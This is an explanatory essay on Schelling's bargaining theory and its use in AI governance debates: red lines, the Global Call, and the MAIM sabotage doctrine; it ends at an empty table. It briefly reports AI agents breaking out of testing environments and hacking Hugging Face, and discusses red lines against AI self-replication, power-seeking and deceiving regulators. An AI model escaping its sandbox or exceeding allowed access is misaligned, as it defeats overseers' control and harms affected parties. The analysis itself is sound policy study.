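# Schelling's theory of bargaining and commitment in arguments about AI coordination

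## Schelling's tools: focal points, commitments, threats and promises

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied how people, firms and governments bargain when no higher authority can enforce a deal. He shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for this work, much of which dates back to two Cold War books. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is a collection of theoretical essays, one of which, *An Essay on Bargaining*, first appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1956. *Arms and Influence* (1966) applies the theory to military power, especially nuclear weapons.

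Both books are about rivals who want different things and who would nevertheless both lose badly if they failed to come to terms. A strike is an everyday case: the union and the employer disagree about wages, but neither gains if the firm goes bankrupt. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and game theorists call a contest zero-sum if whatever one player wins the other loses, as in chess. Schelling thought that conflict of this pure kind hardly occurs between nations outside a war of extermination. Everywhere else, "winning" means doing well by one's own standards, which is different from doing better than the opponent, and two enemies who avoid a ruinous war have each won something. (This is less obvious than it looks. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who became British defence minister, told Schelling that until he read the book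 he had taken conflict and common interest to be separable things.)

Two people who both want a deal must still settle on its terms. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But if each knows the other's limit, each also knows that the other would accept any price in that range rather than lose the deal. Each therefore holds out, expecting the other to give in, and neither has a logical reason to stop at any particular price. Schelling gave two explanations of how people reach agreement anyway. Some outcomes stand out from the rest, and some bargainers find a way to bind themselves to a position.

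### Focal points

Schelling began with a case without conflict. Two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they have not agreed on a place and cannot contact each other. He asked an informal sample, mostly around New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go, and an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. He also asked what time they would go, and nearly everyone said noon.

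Schelling used the term "focal point" (many people now say "Schelling point") for an outcome that people trying to coordinate without talking pick because each expects the others to find it conspicuous. Grand Central can be a focal point for two people trying to meet in New York, even though it is no better for meeting than a hundred other places. Neither person can settle on a place just by predicting where the other will go, because the other is trying to make the same prediction about them, so they need a place that each expects the other to expect.

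In the simplest version, two people each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they name the same side. In Schelling's sample, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. A pair drawn from this sample would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they answered at random. In other trials, 24 of 41 people ticked the top left corner of a grid of sixteen squares, and 36 of 41 split $100 evenly when told to divide it the same way as an unseen partner. People coordinated less well when asked to name any sum of money, which they would win only if everyone named the same sum. In that trial, 12 of 41 chose a million dollars, and most of the others chose various other powers of ten.

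A focal point depends on the group and the period, and it can fade. In a 2005 interview with *Region Focus*, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained where the Grand Central answer had come from. In the 1950s most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer.

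Being the only one of its kind also helps an option become a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists land in unknown spots and must find each other. Both have the same map, and each knows that the other has it, knows that the other knows this, and so on (game theorists call this common knowledge). On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house and met, while four went to four different crossroads.

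Schelling then changed the coin game so that the two sides wanted different outcomes. Matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, matching on tails paid A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch still paid nothing. Heads remained the favourite, chosen by 16 of 22 A-players and 15 of 22 B-players, even though B-players would get a dollar more from matching on tails. Heads was the better choice for B, since against A-players who behave like this it earns B about $1.45 on average, compared with about 82 cents for tails. But nearly all the benefit of having a focal point went to the side it happened to favour. If the players were paired at random, the A-players would average about $1.66 and the B-players about $1.25, which is what either side would average if both tossed coins. Schelling acknowledged that the outcomes in these games are arbitrary, and that people accept them because nothing else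 is available that both would recognise.

Schelling also argued that focal points matter even when people can talk. Negotiators very often settle on round numbers, equal shares, last year's formula or an offer to split the difference. He reasoned that anyone who makes a concession needs a place to stop. A negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who drops to 49 cannot explain why they won't accept 48, so the other side will wait for further concessions. This gives a good deal of power to whoever frames the issue. In one trial, participants had to divide a $25 tax bill between two people with incomes of $100 and $150, without talking. Most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split.

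The questionnaires show that people can converge without talking. There is less evidence for the bolder claim that focal points also influence people who can talk. That claim is an inference by analogy, supported by the appearance of many real settlements. Schelling granted that talking may well create focal points different from those people would find in silence.

### Limits in war that nobody negotiated

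Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, and would not trust an agreement if they reached one. They can still come to an understanding through actions and expectations, which Schelling called tacit bargaining. One of his main examples is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides in the European fighting had it, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield, though they had made no wartime agreement to refrain.

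The rule "no gas" left no doubt about how much gas was allowed, where or in what circumstances. The two sides might instead have allowed gas against soldiers only, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules would have made military sense, and some might have been fairer. But under any rule that allowed some gas, each side would have had to guess which limits the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have destroyed the chance of any limit at all.

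The Korean War of 1950–53 gave him several more. The fighting stayed on the peninsula, which has sea on three sides and, along most of its northern border, the Yalu river. Chinese troops crossed the Yalu to enter the war, but the American-led armies did not carry the ground war across it into China. Nor did anyone use a nuclear weapon. There too the line ran between a kind of weapon and all other kinds, and Schelling thought that a tacit limit on the size of nuclear bombs, or on their targets, would have been much harder to keep. (Whether habit and moral feeling later hardened that line is a separate matter.)

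These limits are all qualitative. They divide one kind of thing from another, whereas a limit of degree marks a point on a scale. Schelling expected qualitative limits to hold better because of what each side can infer from the other's moves. If an army falls back to a river, its enemy can expect it to stand there, and the enemy can advance as far as the river without seeming to want the whole country. Neither inference works ten miles further on, because that spot looks like every other spot. Crossing a river is also hard to do by accident or to explain away. And both sides know that if they break the existing rule, they may not find a new one in time to stop the war from spreading, so each may accept a local defeat rather than be the first to break it. A limit of degree lacks these advantages, and it invites what Schelling called salami tactics, an advance by steps each too small to provoke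 a response.

In one of his trials, which imitates the problem, two commanders who cannot communicate must each draw a line on the same map for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies fight. Fourteen people on each side drew the line along the river. The other fifteen produced fourteen different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings among them, only one would have avoided a clash.

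The historical cases are weaker evidence than the trial, because each side may have held back for fear that the other would answer in kind. Japan used gas during these years against China, which could not retaliate. That suggests the simplicity of "no gas" was not enough without the fear of retaliation. Schelling's own claim was fairly modest. He said that his analysis did not estimate how likely enemies are to find a tacit limit. It only shows where to look for the limit if they both want one.

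### Commitment

The buyer in the house example could make a legally binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the $20,000 the house is worth to him. He could truthfully tell the seller that he cannot go above $16,000 and show the contract as proof, so the seller would have to accept that price or lose the sale.

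Commitment, in Schelling's sense, means visibly giving up one's own future options to change what others expect and therefore do. Contrary to the usual idea of bargaining strength, having more money, choices or authority can be a handicap, because it leaves a negotiator able to concede.

The game of Chicken shows the general pattern. Two drivers head towards each other on a road wide enough for one, and each can yield or drive on. Each cell of the table gives illustrative values of the result, first for driver A and then for driver B.

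| | B yields | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to yield, A does better by driving on (4 rather than 3). If A expects B to drive on, A does better by yielding (2 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so there are two stable results, one in each driver's favour, and the drivers cannot settle on one by reasoning alone. Suppose A cuts the brake cable and locks the steering wheel in plain view, while B still has time to turn aside. A can no longer yield, which removes the top row of the table. B now gets 2 by yielding or 0 by driving on, so B yields, and A gets 4 by having given up the option to yield.

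B can have reason to yield without being certain that A cannot stop. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A driving on. Yielding is then worth 3 − *p* to B on average and driving on is worth 4 − 4*p*, so B should yield if *p* is above one third. If the crash is worse, say −8 for each driver instead of 0, the threshold drops to one in eleven. A rather doubtful commitment can therefore still work when the shared disaster is bad enough. But if both drivers cut their brakes at the same moment, each hoping to be first, they crash. Schelling illustrated this problem with bargainers who mail each other binding final offers, and whose letters cross in the mail.

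Much of Schelling's writing on commitment is about practical ways to make backing down difficult or impossible. The simplest is burning bridges. An army that has destroyed its own line of retreat must fight if the enemy advances, and the enemy knows it. *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland. Evacuation under fire would have been so difficult that the troops had to resist any attack, and the United States probably had to help them. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin served a similar purpose, as what planners called a trip wire. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it impossible for any American government to stay out of the war.

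Someone who cannot bind himself may be able to hand the decision to an agent who has different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small accident more convincingly than its customer can, because it has to think of all its future cases. It is also hard to get concessions from a negotiator whose instructions come from a legislature and cannot be changed before the talks end.

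More often, governments stake their reputation. Schelling read the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress authorised the defence of Taiwan, as mainly a public ceremony to make retreat too humiliating to consider. Staking a reputation requires an audience, so it does not work in secret, and a country that stakes its honour on every small piece of territory will soon impress nobody. The commitment must also be precise. Western governments had a clear commitment to defend the western sectors of Berlin but a vague one to the unity of the city. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they chose to interpret their commitment to the city's unity as not obliging them to use force.

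Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other split their promises into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does too. Whoever pays first may be left to pay alone, so perhaps nobody pays. If they divide the money into many small payments made in turn, neither risks more than one payment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. The last payment still leaves a temptation to cheat, though a small one. Dividing a threat into small steps can also make it more believable. A donor who trims aid a little after each small misuse of funds is more credible than one who threatens to cut it off altogether.

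All these devices can fail. In the house example, the seller might find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would release the buyer from a commitment he wanted to keep. Schelling found it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way for persons or nations to commit themselves. He thought it was mostly an empirical question who can do it, by what means, and with what assurance that the other side will notice.

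### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes two uses of military force, brute force and coercion. A strong enough state can seize a town or destroy an army whatever the enemy wants. To coerce the enemy, it must get the enemy to choose to give way, and pain can do that only if the enemy can avoid it by giving way.

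Coercion works through threats, a word Schelling used more narrowly than most people do. In his sense, a threat is a declaration that one will do something, if a certain event occurs, that one would plainly prefer not to do once it has occurred. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving what Schelling called a warning. He would want to call them anyway, so he is passing on true information. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. A trespasser who understands what the householder wants will believe the warning, but he will conclude that the threat is a bluff unless some commitment binds the householder to carry it out.

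Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Pedestrians, for example, stop trucks by walking out in front of them. Whether a threat works depends on its credibility, meaning how strongly others believe it will be carried out, and the size of the harm matters mainly through its effect on that belief. The threat of execution would deter overtime parking very well if drivers believed it. A government whose only available threat is too terrible to believe may instead threaten to start something that could get out of hand, which Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance.

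A promise is also a commitment, but one made to the other party, who can insist on it or release the promiser from it. The power to make a binding promise benefits the promiser. The right to be sued, which law textbooks list among a corporation's privileges, helps a firm borrow, since nobody would lend money to a firm they could not take to court. Where no court will enforce a promise, two people can fail to reach an outcome they both want. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his victim, and the victim would gladly swear never to identify him, but the victim has no way to make the oath binding.

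Every threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" has no force unless the target also believes the assurance "And if you stop I won't." A game in *The Strategy of Conflict* shows how much a threat depends on this assurance. Schelling calls the players Row and Column, but the game is easier to follow if they are a strong state and a weak state. The strong state demands that the weak one give up a weapon. If the weak state refuses, the strong one can drop the demand (2 points for the strong state, 5 for the weak) or punish it (1 point each). If the weak state complies, the strong one can leave it in peace (4 points each) or take advantage of its weakness (5 for the strong state, 0 for the weak).

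With no commitments, the weak state refuses, rightly expecting the strong state to drop the matter, since the strong state gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by punishing. Suppose the strong state then makes a fully credible commitment to punish a refusal. The weak state still refuses, because punishment leaves it with 1, while if it gives up the weapon the strong state will take advantage and leave it with 0. The weak state complies only if the strong state also binds itself to leave a compliant rival in peace, because complying then gives it 4 instead of 1. The strong state ends with 4 where it might have hoped for 5, but without the assurance it would have got no more than 2.

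In war, a threat without the assurance that compliance will prevent an attack can be worse than useless, because an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has a reason to strike first.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means threatening harm if a rival acts. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threatening harm, or applying it, until the rival acts or stops, because English had no good word for a threat meant to make someone act.

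Deterrence and compellence differ mostly in who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across a road to deter the cars behind him can then wait, because their drivers must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants to force a parked car out of the way has to reach a speed at which he can no longer stop, early enough for the other driver to get clear. Schelling drew several conclusions from this. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the other side can safely delay. "Go back" is also a less clear demand than "stay where you are", because it doesn't specify how far. The trip wire that makes a deterrent threat credible usually also marks the place the enemy must not enter. A compellent move marks no such limit, and the side that starts it may be tempted to enlarge its demands partway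 through.

Assurance is also harder in compellence than in deterrence. A deterrer shows good faith each day he doesn't shoot. Someone who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" has to convince the other side that he won't then demand a second mile, and his only evidence is his record. The lecture notes *credible commitments*, from the University of California, San Diego, go further than Schelling by recommending threats for deterrence but promises for compellence.

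Compellence can succeed, especially when the pressure is gradual and the other side can end it at any time. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Instead of trying to remove them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, which they did.

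### Reasoning actors

All of this assumes that people consciously calculate their advantage according to consistent values. Schelling adopted this assumption because it lets a theorist work out what each side would do, not because he thought it the closest to the truth. He said the results might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. He also noticed that people can benefit from not fitting the assumption. Nobody can coerce someone who does not understand the threat or cannot control himself, so it is sometimes useful to appear to be such a person.

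The questionnaires are the nearest thing to a test of these ideas, and they covered only a few dozen people at a time. *Arms and Influence* uses history, according to its preface, "usually as illustration, not evidence". Some of that history is reason for caution. By Schelling's account, the Communist side seems to have misjudged in 1950 whether the United States would fight for South Korea, and a few months later the Americans failed to understand, or to believe, Chinese warnings against advancing to the Yalu. In his 2008 preface he noted that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew that it had nuclear weapons. The book chapter *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* traces part of the trouble to the bargaining model, which assumes that the two sides share a process for reaching agreements. When they do not, the receiver may find no meaning in a signal that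 is plain to the sender.

People who argue about AI now apply these tools to cases Schelling never considered: limits on what AI systems may do, threats to sabotage a rival's AI project, agreements to slow down, and bargains struck by AI systems themselves. It is an open question how much of his reasoning applies to these cases, because it is often unclear whether rivals can recognize the same focal point or check that a commitment is real.

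## The case for red lines that rivals can recognise

Two governments that fear each other's AI could try to agree on how fast each may develop it and how much risk each may take. Like a buyer and seller haggling over a house, they would face a long range of possible figures with no reason to stop at any one of them. People who campaign for AI red lines hope to avoid that negotiation. A red line, in this debate, is a stated limit on AI capability, behaviour or use that should bring a definite response if crossed. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, as arguing that nations that cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on "what AI must never do".

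Schelling's account of limited war supports such red lines in several ways. Suppose each government would refrain from building AI that copies itself, provided that the other did too. Neither can rely on the other's willingness while it stays private. But if both have publicly endorsed a short rule, it becomes common knowledge, like the map shared by Schelling's parachutists. If the rule also bans a kind of act altogether, a single discovered case is a breach, whatever its size. The government responsible can hardly claim that it misread the rule, and its rival learns something about what it will do next. A total ban also prevents haggling over small increases, because there is no permitted amount to raise.

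Another argument is that red lines serve rivals' own interests. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in 2025, describe them as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross borders. A worldwide rule would also protect those who obey it, because companies could not escape it by moving to a country with laxer laws.

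### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five red lines. The first forbids AI systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Under the next three, no system should act to unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Under the fifth, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

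The signatories also proposed enforcement measures. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to world markets.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), signed, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The newsletter AI Safety in China called it notable that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, since neither had expressed much concern about such risks before. It added that the statement did not commit their companies to anything. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the hosts' own account, *Scientists Call For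 International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The Global Call reached well beyond scientists. Segerie's centre organised it with The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and a research centre at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The launch notice, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. Senior staff of competing American companies signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

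The signatories asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforced red lines by the end of 2026, but did not specify which ones. The organisers publish examples of forbidden uses (social scoring, or delegating nuclear launch authority to AI) and forbidden behaviours (self-replication), and leave the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats.

### How governments responded

The United States refused almost at once. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that month that his government would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but Kratsios repeated the refusal there in nearly the same words, as AFP reported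 in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IISD reported that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, named red lines as one of four priorities. But red lines are not among the recurring themes that CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* identifies in the official summary. Those themes are mostly about unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights and the protection of children.

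The campaign did better in September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) counts 22 countries behind it. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Center also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on handling AI incidents.

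On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to work on common methods for evaluating models and to report serious incidents, and the developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting their models down. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Seven weeks before the campaign's deadline, the governments that did sign had accepted much of the measuring and reporting that a red line would need, but the declaration names no red line.

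### Would strangers pick the same line?

Schelling's questionnaires suggest a way to compare candidate red lines. Researchers could ask an official in Washington and another in Beijing, without letting them confer, to write down a limit that both countries will observe, and see whether the answers match.

The nearest thing to such a trial is a series of six workshops that the Global Call's organisers held in five countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. But the participants already had something in common, since they had all come to discuss red lines with people who campaign for them. Agreeing on an area of risk also leaves open where the line within it should be.

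A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions probably does best. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so officials in both capitals already know it as a shared position. The ban needs no numerical threshold, and it is conspicuous because nuclear weapons are. But it would be hard to verify, because neither side can see inside the other's command system or tell whether an officer is making the decision or just approving whatever the software recommends. It also leaves nearly all AI development unrestricted, which may be part of why the two governments could agree on it.

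"No self-replication" looks almost as good. An article on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, contrasts it with a ban on power-seeking, which is hard to test for because an AI might acquire more computing power for a harmless purpose its user chose. Copying is an identifiable act. But the Beijing signatories and the Global Call's organisers both put copying in the same rule as self-improvement, which comes in degrees. They also word the rule differently. The Beijing version requires human approval and assistance for any improvement, while the Global Call's example covers only significant improvement and requires only authorisation. If an AI designed its own successor while an engineer approved each step but did none of the work, it would seem to break the Beijing rule and satisfy the Global Call's.

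A limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the most precise candidate and the least conspicuous. The Beijing signatories wanted registration above a threshold but gave no figure. Officials who had to supply one came up with different answers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while President Biden's executive order of 2023 put its main reporting threshold ten times higher. Schelling's subjects scattered across the powers of ten in much the same way when he asked them to name any sum of money. (A figure can also go stale, as better algorithms get the same abilities out of less computing.)

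"No superintelligence" is easy to remember, and two strangers might well both write it down. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. But the rule describes a result, and a government can only forbid actions. A developer may not know beforehand which training run will produce such a system, so the rule would have to stop everyone at some earlier point, which the two officials would then have to pick separately.

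That leaves "Shut it all down", the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Zero stands out from every other amount, as it did with poison gas. But the armies in Europe only had to continue not using gas, whereas AI companies are already well past zero. A shutdown is therefore a compellent demand, and it is unclear from the slogan how far back companies would have to go. According to *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an online essay, MIRI's policy is to pause all research that involves smarter-than-human systems, so somebody would still have to decide which research that is. One reader of the essay suggested an "AI summer" instead, in which companies would pause fundamental research and everyone would enjoy the AI that already exists. This proposal at least starts from the rivals' current position, though they might not agree on what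 counts as fundamental.

### Slogans of a few words

The same essay explains that the blunter proposals might win anyway, because policies compete to become focal and only "about five words" of any policy can become common knowledge among a large number of people. The rest changes as people repeat it, and it tends to change in the teller's favour. A company, for example, will lobby for an exemption. Someone who hears a garbled version of "Shut it all down" can work out the original. Nobody can do that with a shutdown that begins only on evidence of "unprompted deception and power-seeking", or with a compute limit that could just as easily have been ten times larger, so whoever passes on the policy can adjust those parts.

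Red lines also have to compete with slogans that encourage a race. "We must beat China" is just as short, and it is partly self-fulfilling, because American steps to hold China back give the Chinese government more reason to race. The slogan favoured in the essay is "Only One Org", under which a single organisation would do all research towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and governments would ban such research everywhere else. This slogan should also become more effective as it spreads, since each country that joins gives the others more reason to join.

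This is plausible, but the essay offers no test of it. Another reader objected that ideas usually spread first and people coordinate around them later, without much reflection, in which case nobody can simply design a focal policy. Governments can also repeat the same words without acting alike. "AI must stay under human control" is short enough for 22 governments to adopt, but an official who knew only those words could not tell which training runs they forbid.

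### The dispute over vagueness

The main objection to the campaign is that many of its lines are unclear, that AI systems may have already crossed some of them, and that the people who signed had different things in mind. A signature on the Global Call shows only that the signatory wants some red lines. GPD (2026), a rights group, also wants them and sees broad agreement on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people, none of which is on the Beijing list. Futurism found a later IDAIS statement "relatively vague" about the risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London, where 76 experts discussed lines in seven areas, from child safety to critical infrastructure, without reaching full consensus.

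The Beijing line on cyberattacks has already been tested, in a way. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether that was a breach depends on whether the harm was equivalent to "serious financial losses", for which the statement gives no figure. The experts in London noted that AI systems were already helping to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. According to the article on the OECD's site, developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Anyone who applied the Beijing rule's burden of proof strictly would therefore have to withdraw models already in use, so the rule is another demand to go back.

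Defenders of red lines reply that a rough threshold is better than none, and that technical bodies can work out the details. The OECD article describes a process in which regulators first define what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The Global Call's organisers want an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

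The first half of this reply is sound if the rivals are playing something like Schelling's coin game, in which both players do better by choosing the same side, whether heads or tails, than by choosing different sides. Then an arbitrary line is good enough. But a government that thinks it is ahead might prefer an unrestricted race to any agreed limit, and then no choice of line will help. The American refusals look more like this second case, since Kratsios objected to international control itself, not to where anyone had drawn a line.

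Schelling's rivers were lines that both armies noticed, and could expect each other to notice, before anyone had written a rule about them. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is exact, but a company could pass it without a foreign government knowing. Critics of red lines are therefore partly wrong to focus on wording, because a line can be vague and still be where rivals expect each other to stop, as the line against using nuclear weapons may be. Defenders have a harder problem, because even a precise definition from technical bodies will not by itself lead rivals to expect each other to stop there.

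An official body might still draw attention to an arbitrary number. Schelling gave the example of a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing the cars. The drivers obey him, although he has no authority, because they need somebody's signals and his are the ones they can all see. An international inspectorate could do something similar by announcing a threshold, and its published findings would make breaches visible. This works less well when there are several competing thresholds, which is roughly the position now, with each company setting its own.

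In September 2026, amid calls from inside the industry to slow down, the Global Call's organisers gave one red line priority over the others. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and their allies urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. They complained that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts would verify. Rivals are more likely to notice one line than ten. But the experts in London had found it hard to set a threshold for self-improvement that was not arbitrary, so the proposal needs an inspectorate whose threshold everyone will accept. The United States has so far rejected international bodies of that kind.

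## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The campaign for red lines depends on governments accepting an outside inspector, which the United States refuses to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) leaves enforcement to the rivals themselves. It argues that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage its project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data.

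### Why a state would sabotage its rival

The argument starts with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may soon have weapons that nobody can resist, and perhaps defences that stop nuclear missiles, leaving other states to survive only on its terms. The watching state therefore has reason to stop the project even if it does not know which of these will happen. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peace.

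The most worrying stage would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. Even if 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of research would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the gap would grow so large. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal an American model, and a nuclear power might protect its arsenal well enough to retaliate. If they are right, a state that is behind has less to fear and so less reason to attack.

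A state that wanted to stop its rival could escalate in steps. It would first spy on the rival to find out what to attack. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers to degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. If that were not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

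They say that states are already in this situation and only have to recognise it, so no treaty is needed. They also list measures to stop it from turning into a wider war. Each side should make clear in advance which steps it might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. States should get better at crippling projects by hacking, so that they have less need of missiles. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They intend the whole arrangement to buy time for a better one, not to last for decades.

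MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, explains that a nuclear power has little reason to strike first if its enemy can still strike back, however valuable the prize. The loser of a race to AGI could not threaten to strike back, because the winner could dominate it in every domain, so a state has to act before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

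If a state would rather sabotage its rival than lose to it, MAIM is a warning in Schelling's sense, not a threat. But whether a state would prefer to attack depends on what the attack might lead to.

### A threat to take a risk

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might end in nuclear war, and few people would believe a government that said it would certainly start one. Schelling's alternative is a "threat that leaves something to chance", which creates a risk of disaster that the person making the threat doesn't fully control. A man in a rowing boat who threatens to capsize it unless the other passenger rows is probably bluffing, since he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat, the passenger has to take him seriously, because it may now tip over whether he wants it to or not.

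An example with invented numbers shows how large the risk of disaster must be before the builder of a superintelligence does better to stop. If the builder succeeds, it gains 10 and the state threatening it loses 20. If there is a disaster, each loses 100. If the builder stops, both get 0. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if the builder carries on. The builder's average payoff from carrying on is then 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*. This is less than 0, the payoff from stopping, if *r* is above 1/11, about 9 per cent.

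Threatening certain disaster can leave the threatener worse off than making no threat if some builders would ignore it. Schelling pointed out that a threat does the threatener no harm when it succeeds, so its size matters only if it might fail. He distinguished burglars who steal for money, who respond to penalties, from burglars who steal for fun and ignore them. Suppose that half of all builders, like the second kind, carry on despite the threat. The threatener gets 0 from each builder who stops and −20(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or −20 − 80*r*, from each who does not, which averages −10 − 40*r*. With no threat, every builder succeeds and the threatener gets −20. It should therefore accept a risk of at most 25 per cent. A threat of certain disaster is worth making only if at most a fifth of builders defy it.

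| Risk of disaster if the builder carries on | Threatener's average result if a fifth defy | If half defy |
|---|---|---|
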